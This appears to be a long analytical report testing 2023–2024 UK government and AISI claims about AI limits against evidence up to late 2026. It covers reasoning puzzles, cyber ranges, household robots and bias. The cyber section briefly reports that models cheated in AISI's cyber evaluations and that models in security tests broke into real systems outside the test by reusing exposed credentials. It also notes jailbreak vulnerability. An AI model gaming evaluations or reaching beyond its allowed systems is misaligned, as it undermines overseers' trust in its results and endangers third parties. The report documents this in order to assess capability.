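Among the 12 most consistent models, scores on the original questions and the variations differed by no more than 4.5 percentage points, so small changes in wording did not make questions systematically harder. This only partly answers the earlier claim about rewording, because all the questions were new. The comparison was therefore between two unfamiliar versions, whereas Wu and colleagues compared a familiar version with an unfamiliar one.

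### Common sense and unfamiliar puzzles

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the US National Security Commission on AI claimed that AI in general lacked common sense. That year, the AI100 panel complained that language models exploited accidental patterns in test questions, a problem close to what later reports called brittleness. Neither group gave a failure rate that later test results could be compared with.

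By May 2024, expert opinion was more divided. In its interim report, the UK government acknowledged that researchers often leave "common sense" undefined. It wrote that models had broad common-sense knowledge in some circumstances and significant gaps in others, and that it was contested whether this amounted to "genuine" common sense.

A test can settle whether a model gives sensible answers about everyday situations. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best score for consistency on reasoning and language questions was 88.9%, equivalent to 16 of the 18 groups. Only four groups in the test deal with common sense and everyday physics, so it covers little of what people mean by common sense.

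The interim report explained "brittle" as being unable to cope with novel scenarios, which is easier to test. The best-known attempt to test this is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Knowing many facts is little help, because each puzzle has its own rule.

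GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles in the first version of the test. In December 2024, an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% within the organisers' cost limit. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved about half. OpenAI had trained the unreleased model on the public practice puzzles, so its training had covered the format, although the test puzzles were new.

The organisers released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and leading models at first solved only a few per cent of its puzzles. Scores have since risen, but each version becomes a weaker test of novelty once developers can train models on similar puzzles. Even so, o3's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot handle new problems at all.

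### Cause and effect

A model can give the right answer without having worked out what causes what. Researchers test for this with two kinds of question, which an invented example can illustrate:

- **Intervention.** A shop adds a delivery charge of £3 to every order. What would the customer pay for goods worth £30? The answer is £33.
- **Counterfactual.** A customer paid £23 for goods worth £20. What would the same customer have paid for goods worth £30? The solver first has to infer the hidden charge from what happened, then keep it fixed while changing the order.

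*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested models on interventions and counterfactuals using computer programs, so the right answers were certain. OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B were almost perfect on interventions but got fewer than half of the counterfactual questions right, because they failed to work backwards from a result to its hidden cause.

*The Path Not Taken* (2026) tested for a similar gap by asking models to predict what a program would do with a given input, and to change the input so that the program took a different path. Many models could do only one of the two. This is a good reason to doubt that they were following how the program worked, since a person who understands a program can usually do both.

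Questions about the wider world are harder to mark. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked models to trace the consequences of imagined changes through long chains of events. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all the models were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine the outcome. An open-ended question about how history could have gone differently has no single right answer, so the scores depend partly on which consequences the markers expected.

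OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models by late 2026, and *Humanity's First Exam* has only two groups of causal questions, too few to show whether those models have closed the gap. Tests like these can show whether a model correctly predicts the effects of a change, but not whether it has identified "the underlying causal basis", because a model with many separate rules of thumb could give the same answers on any finite test.

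### What other people believe

Psychologists often test theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, with stories about false beliefs. In a typical story, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam reads the label but has never seen inside the bag. The test-taker should answer that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate.

Annex A cited two studies from 2023 with differing results. Moghaddam and Honey found that GPT-4 could answer all their theory-of-mind questions correctly when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. Ullman made small changes to the standard stories. In one version, a bag of popcorn was transparent, so Sam could see what was inside. The GPT-3.5 model he tested still answered that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate, which is the correct answer to the standard story.

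*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on false beliefs and indirect requests, but was worse at recognising when a speaker had unknowingly said something awkward. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could often identify the most likely explanation but tended not to commit to one.

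The behavioural part of the claim had therefore weakened by 2024, at least for standard tests. But models still make Ullman's kind of mistake. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. Kelly and colleagues do not report how often models got altered puzzles right, so the 8% is not a failure rate.

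A model's score on theory-of-mind stories cannot show whether the model represents another person's mind or has learned how such stories usually go. In Annex A, the UK government also left open whether language processing could produce theory of mind. Better stories alone cannot settle that question, because it depends on how the model arrives at its answers.

### Pattern matching or reasoning

In its interim report, the UK government reported that some researchers thought current systems lacked essential parts of intelligence, such as causal reasoning and the ability to form abstractions from a few examples. On this view, models mostly match new problems to patterns in their training data, and making them larger will not change that.

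The best evidence for this view is that models' errors often depend more on how familiar a task is than on how difficult it is. Base 9 is no harder than base 8 for someone who understands number bases, but models did worse with it. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 longer numbers to add, its accuracy fell slowly in base 10 and much faster in the other bases, as one would expect if it had memorised many of the base-10 sums. The failures with the transparent bag, the reversed facts and the disguised planning problems fit the same explanation. A person who knew the general method would probably not fail in these ways.

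The best reply to the claim that models only recite comes from the same experiments. A system that only recited would score no better than chance on altered tasks, but models beat chance on most of them. Models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered version too, which suggests that some of the skill carried over. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. Later evidence strengthens the reply. Recall alone would not explain why extra reasoning improved Gemini 4 Carbon's answers so much on rule-following questions, and no model could have memorised the new mathematical proofs of 2026.

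People also answer the question they expect instead of the one they are asked. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that had never happened, three answered with the name of a real treaty. Such a mistake does not show that a person cannot reason, so it does not show that a model cannot reason.

The evidence counts against the strong claim that models only match patterns. A weaker claim, that they do better on familiar problems than on equally hard unfamiliar ones, has more support, and researchers can keep testing it. In Annex A, the UK government suggested that whether models only match patterns may matter less if an ability transfers well to other tasks. For someone deciding whether to use a model, a test on unfamiliar examples of the actual work is more useful than an answer to that general question.

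The sceptics' prediction about size is harder to judge, because developers enlarged their models and also trained them with reinforcement learning to reason in writing. This training was neither simple scaling nor the kind of conceptual breakthrough the sceptics thought necessary, and it helped far more with symbols than with pictures.

### Verdicts

| What is scored | First result to meet the threshold | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
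|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answers to reworded questions | None | Small changes to new questions make little difference, but a 2025 test with disguised names still found a drop | Narrowed |
| Shortcuts that fail on similar problems | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | The best model is right on all 16 tries in 92% of groups; most others fall below 90% | Narrowed |
| Facts learned in one direction only | For facts in the prompt: GPT-4, 2023 | Web search avoids the problem; changes to training reduced it in research models | Narrowed |
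| Often failing at simple problems | GPT-6 Astra and others, by November 2026 at the latest | The best models fail 2% to 4% of the time on questions chosen for their difficulty to models | Narrowed |
| Brittleness on new kinds of problem | For the first ARC-AGI puzzles: o3, April 2025 | Models solve many new puzzles, but familiarity with the format may help | Narrowed |
| Weak reasoning about hidden causes | None | The best models tested in 2026 were still far from perfect | Persists |
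| Inferring other people's beliefs | For standard false-belief tests: GPT-4, 2024 | Models pass standard tests but may miss a changed detail | Narrowed |
| Whether models have "genuine" common sense or understanding | Not applicable | No agreed observation would settle it | Cannot be scored |

Failures on simple problems cannot yet be classed as gone, because models still make elementary mistakes in real use that the benchmark results would not suggest. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra chose a token limit badly. The remaining weakness with pictures also matters outside puzzles, in tasks such as reading a chart or finding the right button on a screen.

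## Cyber security tasks

AISI, now the UK's AI Security Institute, has kept testing the limitation it reported in May 2024, using harder tasks as models improved. No other claim in the official assessments has been followed as closely by the body that made it. The interim international report, written by a group led by Bengio and also published in May 2024, made a broader statement about cyber security.

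| Claim | Source | Evidence | Remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models completed simple challenges for high-school students but "struggled with challenges aimed at university students" | AISI, May 2024 | Its own tests | None |
| There was no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber security tasks | UK government, interim report, May 2024 | Published research | None given with the claim |

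The first claim uses the word "struggled", so by the usual threshold it stops being true when leading models fail fewer than one in ten tasks of at least that difficulty. The second claim is about the available evidence, so it stops being true when good evidence appears, even from a model the public cannot use. The interim report did not define "sophisticated", so the threshold here is a test in which a model repeatedly completes, without human help, a multi-stage attack that would take an expert many hours.

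### The puzzles of 2024

The puzzles are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden string of text, called the flag. Each puzzle has only one correct string, so a program can mark the answer. AISI gave each model three attempts at each puzzle (83 high-school, 12 university and 10 private) and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded.

The best models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles. On the university puzzles, they could sometimes reverse engineer a file (work out what a program does without its original code), but they made no progress on the other types of problem. Cryptography was the hardest subject overall. Scores on the private puzzles were similar to those on the public ones, so contamination probably did not explain the successes.

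This scoring rule is lenient. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solved half of them in three tries would succeed on only about 21% of single attempts, because 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.5. Three tries did not help much on the university puzzles, which makes the failure there more convincing. Poor tools probably don't explain it either, because AISI supplied specialist software for the harder puzzles. But with only 12 puzzles, each one is worth about eight percentage points.

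### From apprentice to expert tasks

AISI later sorted its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models from late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience. Two years later, the best models completed 50%. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years of experience.

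Attacks with several stages were still too hard for models. AISI tests models on these attacks using a cyber range, a network of computers built as a practice target. One range had nine flags, and AISI published results for the first three. Models found the easiest of the three increasingly often but seldom found the other two.

A 50% success rate on apprentice tasks does not meet the threshold for the first claim. Competition results from the same year, 2025, looked better. GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest capture-the-flag events, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. However, a ranking does not show what share of the puzzles the model solved.

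Part of the improvement came from better scaffolds. When AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, the model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to solve a quarter of the tasks.

### How fast the length of tasks grew

AISI also calculates time horizons for cyber tasks, using METR's method but usually requiring success 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. The growth in one year would be:

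- with a doubling time of 8 months, 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times
- with a doubling time of 4.7 months, 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

The next two models AISI reported on, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate. In May 2026, less than eight months after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six AISI tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

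Six tasks are too few to locate a horizon precisely, and AISI had timed people on them only a few times. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the set cannot show where the newest models begin to fail. AISI had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because the models otherwise succeeded too often to give a usable estimate. The 4.7-month figure is more robust, since leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

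The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says the cyber abilities of current models follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one. This disagreement affects forecasts but not either of the 2024 claims, because even with steady doubling, models would have been able to solve the puzzles within a few years.

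Cheating complicates these measurements. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A correct flag does not prove that the model solved the intended problem, so evaluators also need to read the record of the steps the model took.

### Three simulated networks

The first range a model completed was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network with weak defences. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026. AISI has since reported results for two other ranges.

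| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

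Zero Energy is much harder than the other two. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research sections. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that this one had no deliberately planted path.

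The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer.

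Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of consistency, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of such a streak (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes unfinished runs, so its success rate could be lower.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that made the test easier or less realistic:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what the public versions will do.
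- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an attack.
- A set of Windows security features was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines.
- The systems had only the security patches available before September 2026.
- A misconfigured router gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

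AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could also have improved the results.

### Networks with active defenders

The lack of defenders matters most for judging what the models could do to a real company. An attack that lasts 15 hours gives a security team time to notice it, but being noticed had no consequences for the models in this test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, suggests that avoiding detection is a weak point. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's individual network attack challenges and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, hardly better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

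Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The two may have meant different things by "hardened". Zero Energy followed many good security practices, but it lacked some protections and recent patches, and the models started with extra access. Repeating the test with the router fixed would show how much that access mattered.

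Low cost partly offsets the risk of detection. Suppose defenders stop nine attacks in ten (an invented figure). An attacker who pays $168 per attempt could make ten for $1,680, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice, the first failed attempt would often alert the defenders and lower the chance for the rest, but an attacker can also spread the ten attempts over ten companies.

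Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real network in some ways but harder in others. It was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. Real networks also contain old software and forgotten accounts, which give an attacker more ways in. Many organisations' networks may be better monitored than Zero Energy's but less securely built.

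OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if it meets either of two definitions. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them, across many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI believes its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results apply mainly to the second definition, because the range was a simulation and the first definition requires real-world systems.

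### Flaws in real software

Real-world use supports the test results most clearly in finding software flaws. By November 2026, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes these figures from Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, who said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The rise in patching also shows defenders benefiting from the ability that worries them in attackers, though Horne did not say how many of the flaws AI had found.

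Models have also broken into real systems by accident. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These incidents show that models can break into real systems as well as simulated ones, but they are weak evidence of sophistication.

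The same is true of most criminal use so far. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combine cheap models with scaffolds that security testers wrote for legitimate work. One of these, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their attacks were easy to detect. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

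Earlier in November, officials had said that exploitation was not yet rising in step with the discovery of flaws. Both observations can be true, because attackers can use AI to exploit old flaws faster without using the newly discovered ones. Attackers may also be using weaker models than those AISI tested. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap persists, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, would appear between January and April 2027.

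### Verdicts

| What is scored | First result to meet the threshold | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty with university-level puzzles | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, by May 2026 at the latest | Leading models complete far harder tasks, and AI helps to find flaws in widely used software | Gone |
| No substantial evidence of automating sophisticated tasks | Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April 2026 | Two models have taken over a hardened simulated network; no published AISI range has included active defenders | Narrowed |

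The first date is the latest possible one because AISI has not published a repeat of the 12 university puzzles. Its tasks of eight hours or more are a stricter test, so models may have passed the threshold on easier tasks some months earlier.

The second claim arguably stopped being true in 2025, when a model first completed expert-level tasks. April 2026 is the safer date because the 2025 tasks were self-contained, and models still usually failed at attacks with several stages. Three successes in ten attempts are enough to end the claim because it did not mention reliability. In May 2026, AISI was planning to add active defences to its ranges, which would test the part of the claim that remains.

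## Household robots and physical tasks

The UK government named physical work as a weakness of AI in 2023 and 2024. GPT-6 Astra later failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug when researchers connected it to real robot arms a month after its release. In a simulation, the same model took over a hardened company network in every finished run.

| Claim | Source | Evidence | Remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
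| AI is not capable of "performing useful robotic tasks such as household tasks" | UK government, interim report, May 2024 | Agreement among most experts | None |
| Models "cannot yet effectively control physical robots or machines" | The same report | One cited study | None |
| Models' ability to generate robot movements is "relatively rudimentary", partly because data are hard to collect | The same report | Published research | Data collection, already under way |
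| AI for robots suffers from high computing costs, delays in real-time control and trouble adapting to changing surroundings | UK government, Annex A, October 2023 | Published research | Specialised training data, computing on or near the robot |

Robot vacuum cleaners were already useful in 2024, but they run on narrow software, and the claims concern general-purpose AI. The UK government's interim report counted a system as general-purpose even if it used a specialised model derived from a general one, so a language model retrained to move a robot counts.

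A robot counts as "useful" here if it completes a chore of several steps in an unfamiliar home, with nobody steering it, in at least nine of ten attempts, and takes no more than three times as long as a person. The time limit is the most debatable part, because a slow robot could work overnight. The claim that models "cannot" control robots is disproved once models repeatedly complete tasks on real machines.

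### How a model moves a robot

Most robot control models start from a model that has already learned from text and pictures. *HarnessPAI* (2026) describes how developers add an action head, a separately trained network that turns the first network's output into movements. The combination is called a vision-language-action model. One example is π0.7, which the US start-up Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. It joins a Google language model with four billion parameters to an action head with 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

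The system works in a loop:

1. The model receives the latest camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction, such as "put the cups in the sink".
2. The language model combines them into an internal description of the scene and the task.
3. The action head produces a short sequence of commands, called a chunk.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the loop starts again with new images.

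In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), each command to the simulated robot consists of 23 numbers: three for its wheeled base, four for its torso, 14 for its arms and two for its grippers. Each chunk of 32 commands covers about two seconds.

To train such a model, people steer a robot through a task while a computer records the images and commands. The model then learns to produce similar commands from similar images. It cannot simply average the recordings, because if half the operators reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, the average movement would hit the vase.

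Many action heads avoid this problem with flow matching, which trains the network to turn random numbers into one of the good movements. Suppose the recorded command for a joint is 0.8 and the random number is −0.4. The training program mixes them, using a proportion s between 0 and 1:

mixture = (1 − s) × (−0.4) + s × 0.8

At s = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2. The network has to predict the direction from the random number to the command, which is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. On a working robot, the action head starts from fresh random numbers and follows its predicted directions in small steps. Different starting numbers can lead to the left or right of the vase, but seldom to the middle.

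He and colleagues used a newer design, a world action model, which also learns to predict the next video frames. They cite experiments in which removing video prediction from training hurt performance more than switching it off during use. The main benefit of video prediction therefore seems to come from what the network learns in training about how scenes change.

### Why robot data are scarce

When developers began training language models, the web already held enormous amounts of text but almost no recordings of the commands that make a robot wash a dish. People have to produce these recordings in real time. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework, supplied 20,000 demonstrations lasting about 1,950 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person. By comparison, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 million hours to read the three trillion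 tokens in the largest text collections of 2023.

Recordings from one robot may not suit another, because their arms, grippers and cameras differ. Developers therefore train on a mixture of sources. Only 2.4% of the training data for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, came from mobile robots in homes, according to rayansmalik in the newsletter *Startups to Join*. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence described how skills from videos of people begin to transfer to robots as models grow.

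### Tests in unfamiliar homes

π0.5, from April 2025, provides the best evidence from real homes. Physical Intelligence reported that the model could work in entirely new homes, but called it "far from perfect". The newsletter puts its success rate in unseen homes at about 80%. A set of online notes, *pi models*, lists three real homes in which it put dishes in a sink, put items in a drawer, dealt with laundry and made a bed. It had trouble with unfamiliar handles and cabinets that were hard to open.

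The model controlled the robot in these tests, without a remote operator. But the company ran the tests itself, and three homes is a small sample. The 80% figure is second-hand and was reported without speeds.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the later model, π0.7, can use kitchen appliances that were not in its training data. It also folded laundry on a type of robot for which the company had no folding data. According to the online notes, it scored 85.6% and 80% on two measures of folding T-shirts, compared with 90.9% and 80.6% for expert operators. The experts' failures suggest that some of the remaining errors come from the robot's hardware or the difficulty of steering it.

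### Simulated housework

BEHAVIOR tests whole chores that combine moving between rooms, handling several objects and doing steps in the right order. A simulator checks the goal conditions. The Q-score gives partial credit, and full success requires meeting every condition. No person steers the robot during a test.

| System | Who ran the test | Runs | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
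| Winner, 2025 | Organisers, private test | 500 | 0.260 | – |
| He and colleagues, second place, 2026 | Organisers, private test | 2,000 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| A²-MEAS, 2026 | Its developers, public test | 1,000 | 0.641 | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Outside researchers, own test | 100 | – | 37% |

The Q-score more than doubled in a year, although the number of tasks rose from 50 to 100 and the time limit fell from 2 to 1.5 times the average length of a human demonstration. GPT-6 Astra ran once per task, so the gap between it and the specialised systems could be due to chance.

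*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes A²-MEAS, which succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks but in fewer than half of all runs. Small errors add up over a chore. If a chore has ten independent steps and each succeeds 91.5% of the time, the whole chore succeeds only about 41% of the time.

Even these results overstate how well the systems would perform in real homes. The contest uses seven houses, and entrants can train on 200 demonstrations of every task. The goal conditions are also lenient. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) points out that a bacon-cooking task does not require the robot to turn off the stove and counts burned bacon as cooked.

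Scores are lower on tasks chosen for their physical demands, such as placing an object stably or recovering from a disturbance. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a set of 60 simulated tasks, the best of 13 systems, Claude Fable 5.2, fully succeeded on 13 tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra on real robots

GPT-6 Astra has no action head and no robot-specific training, so it is a more direct test of the claim that general-purpose models cannot control robots. The researchers behind *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* connected it to eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid:

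| Task | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one robot arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching, on one wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

Nobody steered the robots, but an operator held an emergency stop and researchers wrote background information for each robot. With one pair of robot hands, the model failed all three attempts to grasp an object, then succeeded in all three after people supplied ready-made grasping movements.

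It was also extremely slow. On the humanoid, the model spent about 90% of each run computing its next command, and one handling task took over an hour. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, reports that a simulated 30-second walking run needed 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two hours and 46 minutes in total.

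Most simulators, unlike a real kitchen, pause while the model decides what to do. The first research team built a simulated apartment whose clock kept running. GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to turn off a burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for another 90 seconds and the egg charred. In another run, the model left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while the robot carried fruit. It also kept pushing an unfamiliar tap that it needed to turn, until the sink overflowed. These few selected failures show what can go wrong but not how often.

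The A²-MEAS action model, a smaller, faster specialised model, did better than the older π0.5 on household tasks. It succeeded in 57.9% of attempts on 12 real tabletop tasks, such as storing objects and preparing food, with 20 attempts at each. π0.5 succeeded in 26.7%. A²-MEAS's success rate is still well below the threshold, even though the tasks did not require the robot to move around a home.

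### Robots on sale and at work

The best-known humanoid for private homes is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X planned the first US deliveries for the end of 2026. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that operators would control it at first, which raised privacy concerns. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described a robot controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

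NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, notes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores. So neither 1X's sales nor its hardware is evidence that AI does housework. No published figure shows what share of NEO's work human operators do.

A laundry robot that Physical Intelligence and Weave Robotics ran at a commercial cleaner's worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to a company figure reported in RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Remote specialists step in when Weave's robots need help, according to a post on Physical Intelligence's website.

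If people controlled the robot for the other 8% of the time, they would work about five minutes per hour. One specialist could cover up to 12 robots if no two needed help at once. Such a service could make money long before the robot could work alone, but it does not meet the threshold, because people still help and the robot does one job in a familiar shop.

Promotional videos are poor evidence of what robots can do because companies often do not disclose whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from the company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous. One had partial labels, five had no disclosure, and Token Runner could not check the last.

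### Whether the old explanations still hold

Computing cost and delay now depend on the kind of model. He and colleagues trained their main model in about 7,100 hours of chip time, which would cost around $14,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The model then controlled 100 simulated robots at once on limited hardware. Chunks of actions also make delays easier to tolerate, because a robot can keep moving while it waits for the next chunk. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has offered to run its models in the cloud for customers' robots.

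Both obstacles remain severe for a large general-purpose model. GPT-6 Astra used more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per BEHAVIOR task, including time spent studying demonstrations. At its testers' rough rate of $1 per million tokens, each task cost more than $70.

Developers can combine the two kinds of model so that the small one proposes movements and the large one checks them. On RoboDojo, a simulated test of two-armed handling, π0.5 alone succeeded 6.9% of the time and GPT-6 Astra alone 15.6%. Together they reached 25.8%, and 54.2% when GPT-6 Astra could also study demonstrations. The combination improves the robot's choices but brings back some of the cost and delay.

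The gain from demonstrations suggests that a lack of data still limits robots. There is seldom a recording of someone steering the same robot through a chore in a new home. Robots also still struggle to adapt for the same reason, as the tap and the unfamiliar handles show. Both problems are made worse by errors in interpreting camera images, which leading models also make in other tests.

Some mistakes in physical work cannot be undone, a further difficulty that neither UK government paper listed. A robot cannot reverse a spilled drink the way a coding agent can restore an earlier version of its code. Extra attempts tripled GPT-6 Astra's success on RoboDojo when researchers raised the step limit tenfold, but real machines allow fewer retries. An overheating torso ended both of one robot's attempts to collect flowers, and contact with a table often triggered a safety stop.

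### Verdicts

| What is scored | First result to meet the threshold | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful household tasks | None | Robots complete some chores in unfamiliar homes, but not reliably enough to work unassisted | Persists |
| No effective control of physical robots | π0.5, April 2025 | Handling rigid objects often works; cloth, plugs and long tasks remain difficult | Narrowed |
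| High computing costs and delays | For specialised models: π0.5, April 2025 | Small models can control robots in real time; large general-purpose models are too slow and expensive | Narrowed |
| Poor adaptation to changing surroundings | None | Unfamiliar fixtures and changes during computing still cause failures | Persists |

π0.5's reported 80% is the closest any result comes to the threshold for "useful". An independent trial could settle how close it is by placing robots in, say, 20 homes that the developer has never visited, assigning the same chores in each, and publishing the time taken and every minute of remote help.

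## Bias, opacity and weak safeguards

The official assessments of May 2024 included claims about how models behave and how well people understand them, as well as claims about what AI cannot do. One success by a model cannot disprove claims about behavior or understanding, as it could a claim that AI cannot fold laundry or prove a theorem.

| Claim | Source | Evidence | Remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
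| Bias is "a well-evidenced problem and remains unsolved for general-purpose AI" | UK government, interim report | Published studies | Measures at every stage from design to use |
| Most of a model's inner workings "are inscrutable, including to the model developers" | UK government, interim report | How developers train models | Interpretability research, then at an early stage |
| All tested models "remain highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks" | AISI | Its own tests | None |

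Because "unsolved" is not a measurable threshold, bias counts as solved here when leading models recommend equally qualified groups at rates within one percentage point of each other, in both simple and realistic tests. The opacity claim is about "most" of a model's computation, so it would stop being true once researchers could account for more than half of what a leading model computes when it produces a typical answer. The claim about safeguards stops being true when basic attempts to bypass them usually fail against leading models.

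### The same job applications for 14 models

In the interim report that the UK government published, independent experts named recruitment, lending and healthcare as areas where biased decisions could do serious harm. Recruitment is a good area to follow over time because economists had already developed a test for employers, in which they send out applications that differ only in whether the applicant's name is distinctively Black or White in the United States. In a field experiment at 108 American companies, employers called back applicants with White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black names.

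*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists audits of language models from 2023 and 2024, some of which found favouritism towards women and minorities while others found penalties against minority applicants. The audits used different models, applications and measures, so comparing them could not show why their findings differed.

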